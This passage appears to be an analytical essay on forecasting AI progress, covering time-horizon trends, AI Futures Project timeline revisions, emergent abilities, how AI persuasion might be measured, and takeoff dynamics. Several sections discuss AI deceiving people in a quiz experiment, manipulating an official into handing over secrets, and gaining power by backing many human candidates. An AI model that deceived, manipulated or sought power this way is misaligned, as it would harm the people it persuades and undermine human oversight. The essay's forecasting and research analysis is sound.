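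The delay could be longer. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but the difference is a good reason not to assume all horizons grow at the same pace. Forecasters who predict when AI will do "a month of work" should therefore specify the kind of work.

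### Forecasting the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone that it calls the Automated Coder. A leading AI company that had one would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the AI Futures Model dates it in four steps:

1. Relate METR's time horizon to effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms.
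2. Choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
3. Read off how much effective compute corresponds to that horizon.
4. Project when a leading company will have that much, given its chips, its researchers and the help it gets from AI.

Using effective compute instead of calendar time lets the model account for changes in the pace of research. Suppose an Automated Coder needs 100 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, reaching that level takes two years. If AI assistance raises growth to twentyfold a year, it takes about a year and a half.

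The forecasters also have to decide whether each doubling of the time horizon will take as long as the last. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total for infinitely many doublings is:

3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months

The horizon would become infinite in three years, which could happen in practice if AI became able to do tasks of any length. With a constant doubling time, it would always stay finite. A few years of data can't easily distinguish these curves because they look very similar at first.

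The project's forecasts changed several times in a year. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the project and Eli Lifland is one of its main forecasters. Each date in the table is a median, so the forecaster thought the milestone was equally likely to come before or after it.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Progress was slower than in *AI 2027* |
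| April 2026 (Q1) | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | Time horizons were doubling faster |
| August 2026 (Q2.5) | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods gave similar dates |
| November 2026 (Q3.5) | 2027, for a harder milestone | 2027, for a harder milestone | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

In December 2025, Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario (The Independent, *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With data up to July 2026, they raised the estimate to 75%.

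The April change came mostly from time horizons. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. If ten doublings remained, Kokotajlo's cut would bring the forecast forward by 15 months. He also lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months. He was judging what the job requires, which better measurements of AI would not have settled.

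In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, identified two serious weaknesses in using time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and forecasters disagree about how much the doubling time will shrink. They added a method based on company revenue and another, which they preferred, based on coding uplift. Uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help at all, so they extrapolate the amount above 1:

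Months remaining = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. This gives 5 × log2(19 / 1), or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. The result depends heavily on current uplift, which is hard to measure. An earlier METR study found speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With current uplift at 1.04, the same formula gives 44 months, which moves the date to spring 2030.

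### The November 2026 revision

The largest revision followed METR's study of Anthropic, published in November. METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

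They responded by running the model with many combinations of assumptions and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. They also extended several simpler trends, which mostly pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress. A company would choose this system alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a system is harder to build than an Automated Coder, so the forecast implies that coding will also be automated by then.

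Much of this revision depends on a single estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, including the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing. But METR had eleven weeks of access to internal data that no outside forecaster had seen, including results for three models better than any public one.

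The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He notes that small changes in the rate of an exponential can shift dates dramatically. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved by about a year and a half between December and April, even though coding is the ability with the best data.

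### Sudden jumps and smooth trends

Extrapolation fails if an ability appears without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as three-digit addition, models did very badly over a wide range of training compute and then improved sharply, so nobody could have predicted the improvement by extending the flat part of the curve.

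Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method creates many of the sudden jumps in benchmark scores. If a test gives credit only when all ten steps of an answer are correct, a model that gets each step right independently with probability p passes with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of passing the test |
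|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model's accuracy per step rises steadily, by only 15 points, but its test score rises from 11% to 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit to the same kinds of answers, performance improved much more smoothly.

Later research suggests that scoring doesn't fully explain sudden improvements. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality, even with a continuous score. Some sudden improvements may still be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that training smaller models on a task made the improvement appear earlier. In the best cases, this let them predict the improvement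 for models with up to four times as much compute.

The dispute is also partly about units. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that calling a change a leap requires a scale where each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Benchmark scores can rank models, but a ten-point gain may be a small improvement at one end of a test and a large one at the other.

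For persuasion, the risk of a surprise depends on the level. The average shift on an attitude scale gives partial credit, since moving someone from 40 to 45 counts, so the scoring is unlikely to cause a sudden jump. Level 4 includes acts that involve sacrifice or risk, which people either do or don't do. An AI trying to get an official to hand over a secret might have to get a reply, win his trust, explain away his doubts and stop him from calling a colleague. With ten such steps, the table above would describe its success rate, although in practice trust won early would probably make the later steps easier. Someone who recorded only whether officials handed over secrets would see very few successes for years, followed by a rapid rise. Recording how far each attempt got would give earlier warning.

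### Why persuasion has no time horizon

METR can place tasks on one scale by how long each takes a skilled person, but persuasion has no similar unit of difficulty. A debater who talks to someone for 140 minutes probably won't shift their views ten times as much as one who talks for 14, and some people won't change their minds however long the conversation lasts. The difficulty also depends on the listener. One sentence may persuade a minimum-wage worker to support a higher minimum wage, while an employer with forty such workers may be almost impossible to persuade.

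METR's tasks also exclude most of what makes persuasion difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and real work. A program can score every task, none involves another independent agent, and mistakes have severe consequences in only a few. Persuasion depends entirely on how another person responds, and one clumsy message can end the conversation. A longer time horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't imply a proportionate gain in persuasion.

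METR recently added a task closer to persuasion, in which models judge philosophical arguments. The models did worse than humans, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI had already out-persuaded champion debaters by then, so a test of judging arguments would have been a poor way to predict when AI would do so.

Measuring persuasion also requires people. METR usually takes one to two weeks to test a model, using about 1,000 runs. Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, partly because human persuaders and participants had to be online at the same time. Testing only AI persuaders would be easier and quite cheap. The slowed-down AI was tested in about 1,400 conversations. At 14 minutes each and £12 an hour, that many would cost roughly £4,000 in participants' time, before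 surveys and a control group. The comparison with the unrestricted AI still had a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, which could hide a year of modest progress.

Few researchers have repeated a measurement under the same conditions. The clearest example is the levers study, which compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. Two versions of one model give a slope, but they can't show whether that slope is typical or whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

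The attitude scale is also bounded, so the doubling formula soon gives impossible values. If people start at an average of 50, an effect of 12.9 points can't double twice before reaching the limit. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would completely convert everyone in about seven months, which is absurd. An S-shaped curve would stay within the limit, but forecasters can't tell where it will level off until growth starts to slow. METR gives the same reason for not fitting one to time horizons.

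### Crossing a narrow human range

Despite these problems, the narrow human range for persuasion helps with forecasting. In the debater experiments, it was only about 5 points (4.7 to 9.7). In chess, by contrast, three decades passed between a program's first tournament win against a person, in 1967, and Deep Blue's victory over the world champion, in 1997.

GPT-4o gained 3.5 points in the seven months between its two versions, or half a point a month. At that pace, a model as persuasive as a random layperson would match the coached champions in roughly ten months. That pace is probably faster than usual, since it comes from one large improvement to one model. Based on the trend in the levers study, closing the same gap only by making models larger would take about three tenfold increases in compute. Even so, researchers who tested AI once a year could find it no better than ordinary people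 in one test and ahead of every human group in the next.

The human range could be much wider for persuasion in person or over several months, in which case AI would take longer to cross it. A forecaster should measure the range for the particular kind of persuasion before assuming that AI will cross it quickly.

### Crossing before anyone measured it

AI had probably passed the best human groups in text conversation before the debater experiments began. The first experiment started on 16 October 2025, before Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 existed, and its AI models averaged about 14 points against 8.3 for the debaters, so the older models as a group had already crossed the threshold. The average doesn't show that each model had crossed it. But Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful differences in their estimates between experiments, even though newer models came out in the meantime, so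 the result doesn't seem to have depended on the newest models.

The levers study suggests an earlier date. In it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than the 9.7 points the best human group later achieved. Subtracting the 3.5-point gain puts the August 2024 version at about 8.3, the same as the debaters before coaching. At face value, these results suggest that AI matched champion debaters in the second half of 2024 and passed even coached ones by March 2025. The two studies used different issues, prompts and conversation lengths, so either date could be wrong by many months.

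If March 2025 is right, about seven months passed before anyone began testing AI against experts, and 14 months before the experiments were complete. The delay has three parts:

Delay = wait before a test begins + time to run it + time to publish it

If tests for a threshold run once a year, an AI that crosses it will wait six months on average for the next test. If the test takes seven months, as these experiments did, people learn about the crossing 13 months late on average, not counting the time to publish. METR's time horizon would grow about twelvefold in that time. Forecasters who date a threshold by its first demonstration will therefore tend to date it too late, and the error matters most when AI is improving fastest.

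### Data that would allow a forecast

A proper forecast needs a series of tests in which only the AI changes. The simplest way to get one is to include the same old model in every round for comparison. It should be a model that anyone can download, because companies change or retire the models they host. If people become harder to persuade or the issues change, both the old and the new model should be affected, and the difference between them will still show roughly how much AI has improved.

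If researchers ran a round every three months for two years, each with a margin of error of 1.4 points, they would know the average yearly gain to within about 0.7 points, provided progress was steady. With a measured gain of 3 points a year, a threshold 10 points away would be between 2.7 and 4.3 years off. That range is wide, but far better than anything forecasters have now. Including companies' unreleased models would also shorten the delay between a crossing and its discovery.

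Thresholds above level 2 need other measurements. For level 3, researchers would have to repeat the long field tests described earlier with each new generation of models.

Level 4 requires a scale without an upper limit, which money could provide. Researchers could ask one group how much they would have to be paid to do various harmless but inconvenient things, such as giving up a Saturday or deleting a favourite app. The difficulty of each act would be the payment at which half of the group agreed to do it. An AI would then try to persuade a different group to do the same things without payment, and its score would be the most difficult act that it could get half of them to do.

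This score could double many times, so METR's formula would apply. If AI could get people to do £5 acts today and that amount doubled every year, it would reach £500 in about 6.6 years. Researchers couldn't ethically test acts that would seriously harm someone, so they would still have to extrapolate to those. They would also need to test human persuaders on the same acts, because the level 4 threshold depends on what humans can achieve.

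## What forecasters predicted about persuasion, and how far it could go

People who forecast AI persuasion have mostly relied on judgement because they had no series of measurements to extrapolate. The table lists six such forecasts. Kokotajlo wrote the first two and co-wrote a third, the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). The others are Barnes's odds, Altman's prediction and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

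| Forecast | Date | Claim | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persuasion Tools* | November 2020 | AI persuasion will improve gradually before AGI, and so will defences against it | 3 |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | August 2021 | AI will strengthen propaganda and censorship and help split the internet along ideological lines | 3 |
| Barnes | 2021 | 15% chance that highly competent persuasion will be possible at least a year before long-horizon strategic planning | Lower edge of 4 |
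| Altman | October 2023 | AI will be superhuman at persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence | 2 or 4 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI will be "wildly superhuman" at politics by December 2027 | 4 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | AI will not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest | 4 |

### The early forecasts

Kokotajlo wrote *Persuasion Tools* a few months after the release of GPT-3. He described several kinds of tool, including chatbots retrained to promote an ideology and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. He thought such tools would make people somewhat worse at reasoning together, but he didn't expect them to drive the world insane.

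The forecast has held up fairly well. Chatbots became good long before AGI, their persuasive effect has grown a few points at a time, and real campaigns have shown only weak effects. But the forecast gives no numbers for "gradual" or "not massive", so almost any outcome short of a collapse in public reasoning would fit it.

His claim about defences is mostly untested. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so one obvious defence seems weak. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to show similar groups the same AI messages several years apart and see whether the later group was harder to persuade.

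*What 2026 Looks Like* was right about a good deal of AI technology. According to *AI 2027*, it predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, sweeping controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT, though it also got many things wrong. Its predictions about propaganda look less accurate so far. The covert operations that OpenAI caught in 2024 had almost no audience. The internet may well be more divided than it was in 2021, but it would be hard to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

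Barnes gave persuasion a 15% chance of arriving at least a year before long-horizon planning, and so far it does not appear to have done so. Models now complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, which is at least a start on long-horizon planning. No experiment has shown people trusting an AI above every other source after hearing that it may lie to them. However, her estimate assumed a dedicated effort of about $100 million, and the published attempts to train a persuasive model were far smaller.

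### Altman and the word "superhuman"

Altman's prediction that AI will become superhuman at persuasion well before it becomes superhuman at general intelligence is less informative than it sounds. If superhuman general intelligence means outperforming people at virtually every task, it includes persuasion, so AI can hardly become generally superhuman first. Only the claim that persuasion will come "well before" could easily turn out to be wrong.

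He was right if he meant level 2, because AI was beating champion debaters in text by about November 2025, and more than a year later it is still not superhuman in general. If he meant level 4, the prediction is still open. Some forecasters expect superintelligence within a year or two, and if they are right, superpersuasion would have to arrive almost immediately to come well before it.

The term is vague, so it is easy to claim that superpersuasion has been achieved. In *Import AI 414*, Clark (2025) declared that it had arrived, citing the quiz experiment in which Claude beat paid online workers. The word appeared again in his newsletter a year later, this time for the debater experiments. Neither result involved people doing something that no human could have talked them into.

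A commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion* doubts that a better definition would help, because developers would soon optimise for any strict benchmark, which would then stop measuring the real ability. This problem is serious for a benchmark that companies can train on repeatedly, but less serious for a forecast, because the forecaster can describe an experiment in advance and have independent researchers run it once, on new topics and new people.

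### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has three conditions. The humans must be trained persuaders, the AI must do much better than them, and the people being persuaded must act against their own interest. Existing experiments meet some of these conditions, but none meets all three.

The debaters and canvassers were trained, and AI's effect was about 1.6 times that of the uncoached debaters. But supporting a policy in a survey isn't against anyone's interest. Giving part of a £1 bonus to charity costs the giver money, though few people would call it self-harm.

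The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to meeting the third condition, because people lost money when they followed bad advice. Claude's deception did about twice as much damage as human deception, but the human deceivers were untrained online workers who could earn a bonus.

The prediction therefore still stands, but it hasn't been properly tested. Researchers could test it by repeating the quiz with professional salespeople or champion debaters arguing for the wrong answers. If Claude's successors still did twice as much damage as these experts did, that would be strong evidence against the prediction, at least for small losses that people don't expect. The quiz wouldn't test whether people can be persuaded to act knowingly against their interest, which is much harder.

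### Political skill in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. In the race ending, a fictional AI called Agent-5 scores 4.0 for politics and 3.9 for forecasting in December 2027, both of which count as "wildly superhuman". December 2027 is still a year away, so nobody can judge the forecast yet.

The forecast will be difficult to score even then, because a score of 4.0 doesn't correspond to any particular number of votes or changed minds. The same persuasive skill could also look decisive or useless depending on whom it helped. If an AI's help multiplied a politician's odds of taking power by ten, someone who began with a 50% chance would end up with a 91% chance, while an outsider who began at 1% would end up at about 9%.

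The people behind the score were also less confident than it suggests. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the scenario, reports in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that the team debated whether to include superpersuasion and settled on "weakly predicting" that it is possible. He adds that the story would not change much if it were impossible. *AI 2027* also warns that everything after 2026 is much less grounded than what comes before.

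One of its smaller predictions is that by July 2027, 10% of Americans, mostly young people, will consider an AI "a close friend". This will be easier to check, because a survey could settle it. It also bears directly on level 3, since an AI friend is the most plausible route to large and lasting effects.

### How forecasters have done on AI generally

None of these six forecasts came from an expert panel or a prediction market, where the organisers have to decide in advance what would count as a yes. Panels do forecast AI, but the questions Todd (2026) uses to score forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* are about things like maths, coding and revenue, for which someone regularly publishes figures.

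A persuasion question would need the same kind of clear result. The organisers could ask, "By the end of 2028, will a preregistered experiment find that an AI persuades at least twice as many people to give up £100 of their own money as professional salespeople do?" A "no" could also mean that nobody had run the experiment, so the organisers would need either to fund it themselves or to cancel the question if nobody ran it.

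Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. His results show how far judgement can be trusted when the questions are clear.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
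| METR time horizon at 80% success, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |

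Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the people he compares himself with, but his forecasts on the first two questions were still much too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

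He couldn't tell whether the 2024 speedup in AI progress would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and he blames his early errors partly on this approach.

Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on computer use (60% against 72.6%), though it was 20 points too low on a hacking test. These forecasts covered only about a year, so a persuasion forecast that reaches several years ahead probably deserves less trust.

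Not every forecast about AI should move earlier. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Persuasion shows a similar gap between ability and effect, since AI beats experts in conversation but its measured influence on elections remains small. Someone correcting for past errors should therefore expect AI's persuasive ability to improve sooner than they first guessed, but they have much less reason to expect level 3 sooner.

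Forecasting Level 4 is different because Level 4 may not be possible at all. A good record on benchmarks is little evidence of whether it is.

### The best human and the natural limit

Alexander argues that superpersuasion is possible because the best human persuader is unlikely to be near the limit of persuasive ability. If the limit were just above the best human, many talented people would be bunched up close to it. He thinks charisma instead follows a bell curve, with someone like Bill Clinton at the far end, as Usain Bolt is in sprinting.

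On this view, how good the best human persuader is depends on chance and the size of the population. A talent six standard deviations above the average occurs in about one in a billion people, so around eight people alive today should have it. If the population were a hundred times larger, its best persuader would probably be better than Clinton. The best persuader alive today is therefore unlikely to be exactly at the limit of what is possible.

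Alexander imagines a progression from the coolest person in a group of school friends, to a really good salesman, to Steve Jobs, and then to an AI one, two or three steps further. He does not mean instant hypnosis. Such an AI would be more persuasive than any human, but it might still fall short of level 4, which requires success with most of the people it chooses. Jobs failed to persuade plenty of people, and an AI one step beyond him might too.

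For text conversation, the debater experiments support Alexander's conclusion. AI was more persuasive than every human group, so the best humans cannot have been at the limit. They give much less support to his picture of charisma. Pooling their groups of persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that individual ability had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. If that figure holds for coached champions, someone six standard deviations above their average would have an effect of:

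9.7 + 6 × 0.7 = 13.9 points

That is roughly what AI achieves already. On these figures, a one-in-a-billion talent for persuasion is worth about 4 points on a 100-point scale.

Individual debaters differed very little, and the slowed-down AI only matched the coached champions. This could mean that about 10 points is near the limit for short, slow text conversations.

This is weak evidence, though. Each uncoached debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's talent well. The 275 people tested are also unlikely to have included anyone as charismatic as Bill Clinton, and the bell curve may underestimate how much more persuasive the very best people are. Text chat with a stranger also leaves out voice, face and fame, which are a large part of what people mean by charisma.

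### How much people can read

AI seems to have beaten the debaters mostly by providing more information, and people can take in only so much. Slowing the AI down cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving of claims. If each doubling of claims added the same amount, doubling AI's effect from 13.9 points would take around 1,500 claims, or more than 100 a minute in a 14-minute conversation.

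People would run out of time to read long before that. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Participants needed much of the remaining time to think and reply, so twice as much text would not fit.

This is good evidence against reaching level 4 through sheer volume in one short chat. It is weaker evidence against longer relationships, in which an AI could spread its claims over months, or against an AI that needs fewer claims. Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine why the number of claims matters. They suggest three possibilities:

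- Each claim adds a little to the effect.
- More claims make it more likely that a person will come across the one that convinces them.
- People treat a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

The second possibility, that one claim in 37 accounts for most of the persuasive effect, would leave the most room for improvement. An AI that could pick out that claim in advance would persuade people just as well in two sentences, and could use the rest of the conversation for something else. Current models don't seem able to do this, since giving them personal details about the listener adds less than half a point on average.

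### Combining the skills of many persuaders

Alexander's second argument doesn't depend on the bell curve. Even if an AI couldn't beat the best human at any one style of persuasion, it could combine the charm of Clinton, the strategy of the British political adviser Dominic Cummings and the appeal of Taylor Swift. People who resist salesmen may be persuaded by a writer who seems clever and clear-headed, and an AI could use whichever style each person is most susceptible to.

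How much this helps depends on whether different styles work on different people. Suppose there are ten styles and each works on 10% of the population. If susceptibility to one style is independent of susceptibility to the others, an AI that could use all ten would persuade:

1 − 0.9^10 = 65% of people

If all ten work on the same gullible 10%, combining them adds nothing.

The available evidence suggests a lot of overlap, at least for political arguments. Tailoring adds little, and AI's lead over humans held in nearly every group of participants. But the studies tailored only the content of an argument, using a few facts about the listener. They did not compare a charming persuader with a stern one, or let an AI spend weeks finding out which suited someone best. The independence that Alexander's argument needs is therefore unproven, and there is some evidence against it.

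Some of the skills on his list may also not transfer to an AI. Otto von Bismarck, another of his examples, had the Prussian state behind him, and Swift's fans have spent years listening to her. An AI can copy how such people talk but not their position. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* points out that the same words have a different effect when they come from a big, scary-looking man, a small child or an AI.

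Alexander suggests giving the AI a video avatar of the most attractive person the listener has ever seen. That might make it more persuasive, but video has added little to text in political messaging. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither result rules out a larger effect from an ideal face and voice.

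### Evolution

Evolution may have left AI little room to improve on human persuasion. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* reasons that persuading others has long helped people survive and reproduce, whereas proving theorems has not. The commenter therefore expects human brains to be close to their best at persuasion but far from it at mathematics, and AI to become superhuman at mathematics long before persuasion. Barnes applied similar evolutionary reasoning to listeners.

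AI beat champion debaters in text by November 2025. At the end of that year it scored only about 40% on FrontierMath, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open maths problems. The commenter's prediction that mathematics would come first was therefore wrong if beating debaters counts as superhuman persuasion, but right if only level 4 counts.

The premise is probably true of face-to-face persuasion between people who know each other, because human defences against persuasion evolved in that setting. They did not evolve to handle a stranger who can produce 37 relevant claims in 15 minutes. Participants could not tell when the AI's claims were false, which suggests that these defences don't work well here.

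People would also be worse off if they resisted all persuasion, because they depend on information from others far more than other apes do. Evolution therefore had to leave them open to persuasion by sources that seem competent and well-meaning, and an AI that is usually helpful would look like such a source. Evolution gives us a reason to doubt that there are magic words that work on anyone, but much less reason to doubt that an AI could earn someone's trust over a year and then misuse it.

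Adults resist large changes of belief. *Slightly super persuasion will do* observes that religions find it very hard to convert adults and have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest or official adoption. Its author still expects superintelligent AI to do better, arguing that a god who answers prayers is easier to believe in. That is a reasonable guess about some people, but persuading them would fall far short of converting most of a chosen group.

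### Persuaders who succeed only sometimes

Sceptics also point out that no human persuader succeeds reliably. Famous politicians usually rise to power only once or twice, in circumstances that suit them. In sales, once someone has a fairly low minimum of skill, finding the right customers and making many attempts seem to matter more than additional skill. If the outcome depends mostly on luck and timing, even a very intelligent persuader might do only slightly better than a competent one.

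The small differences between individual debaters fit this view. Skill does matter somewhat, since laypeople selected through the tournament did better than random ones, though they also had more practice and were paid more.

*Slightly super persuasion will do* argues against attributing too much of political success to luck. It notes that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opportunity, but an AI could wait too, and it could back many people at once and concentrate on those making progress. If each had an independent 1% chance of taking power, backing 100 of them would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

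The calculation is too generous, because the attempts wouldn't be independent. The same essay reports an objection that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice new ways of gaining influence and push back. If one plot were exposed, everyone would be on guard against the other 99. Even if the strategy worked, it would show that an AI could gain power through ordinary persuasion and patience, without superpersuasion.

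A better reply to the sceptics is that humans may be unreliable at persuasion because they get so little feedback. The results of persuasion are noisy, so it takes many conversations to learn whether a new approach is slightly better. By the sample-size formula used earlier for field tests, detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 9,800 conversations with each approach, or nearly 20,000 in total. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 in their whole careers, too few to confirm even one such improvement by trial and error alone.

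A chatbot service with a million suitable conversations a day could run about 50 of these tests daily. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that many persuasive strategies might work well after enough refinement, but that no human has the data or time to refine them. A chatbot service could do this refinement, provided the company can find out afterwards what people believe or do. It is less clear how many 1-point improvements exist, or how many would still work once people got used to them.

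### Finding susceptible people and choosing targets

The most dramatic evidence for superpersuasion comes from people who become deluded during long conversations with chatbots, which the press often calls "AI psychosis". *Slightly super persuasion will do* treats these cases as proof that AI can already "hack" humans, since some people damage their own lives and gain only a feeling of being special or important. It accepts that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that smarter models will affect healthier people too.

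The cases show that a chatbot can contribute to extreme changes in belief and behaviour, which a 14-minute experiment could not have shown. But they don't show that a chatbot could do this to a chosen person. If one user in 100,000 is this vulnerable, a chatbot with 500 million users would produce 5,000 such cases, even though almost none of its users were at risk.

Con artists and cult leaders approach many people and keep the few who respond, so their success is weak evidence of how well they would persuade a stranger picked at random. AI can search for susceptible people on a far larger scale, and could gain thousands of devoted followers without reaching level 4.

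Level 4 requires an AI to persuade most of the people on a list that someone else drew up. Researchers could look for early signs of this ability by picking participants at random and having the AI spend several weeks trying to persuade each of them to make a harmless sacrifice, such as giving up a hobby for a month. They could then measure the share who complied, keeping people who stopped replying in the total. If 5% complied, compared with 1% for the best human persuaders, the AI would be much more persuasive than people but still far from persuading most participants.

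## How persuasion changes the speed of a takeoff

AI could become far more persuasive than any human without AI progress speeding up. Most forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on AI doing AI research, and a better training method works whether or not anyone is persuaded of anything. Persuasion can affect the speed of a takeoff only through the people who fund, permit or stop the research. How much those people affect the speed depends on how fast the research would go if nobody hindered it.

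### The software feedback loop

In a software feedback loop, AI improves AI software, and the improved AI then does more or better research. The loop doesn't need new chips. If the AIs doing this research find a way to run on half the computing power, their company can run twice as many of them on the chips it already has, and all of them can look for the next improvement.

Economists describe research with equations of this kind:

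g = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The variable A is software quality, which here means the amount of work a company's AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and g is the growth rate of A. R is research effort, and the exponent λ is the return to that effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast rather than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same results. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as software improves. The factor k covers everything else that affects the pace, such as the number of chips.

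Once AI does all the research, effort rises in step with software quality, so A can replace R:

g = k × A^λ × A^(−β) = k × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
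|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 111% |
| Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months | 45 months | 100 months |

Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold and would take 60 months at a constant six months each. A modest change in β therefore more than doubles the time needed.

Even the accelerating case takes almost four years. A takeoff of about a year would need a much higher λ/β or a much faster start. If k were four times larger, the first doubling would take six weeks and all ten would take about 11 months. Persuasion might raise k by helping a company get more chips, but it can't make new ideas easier to find.

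### Whether computing power limits the loop

The main objection to a fast software loop is that AI researchers would run out of computing power for experiments. They could think of many new training methods, but they would have to test them on chips, and the loop doesn't produce more chips.

A simple version of the equation shows how much this could matter. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and computing power:

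R = labour^0.5 × computing power^0.5

If the number of AI researchers doubles and computing power stays the same, effort rises only 1.4-fold, so the return to AI labour (λ) falls from 0.6 to 0.3. With β at 0.5, λ/β drops from 1.2 to 0.6, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last instead of 7% less time.

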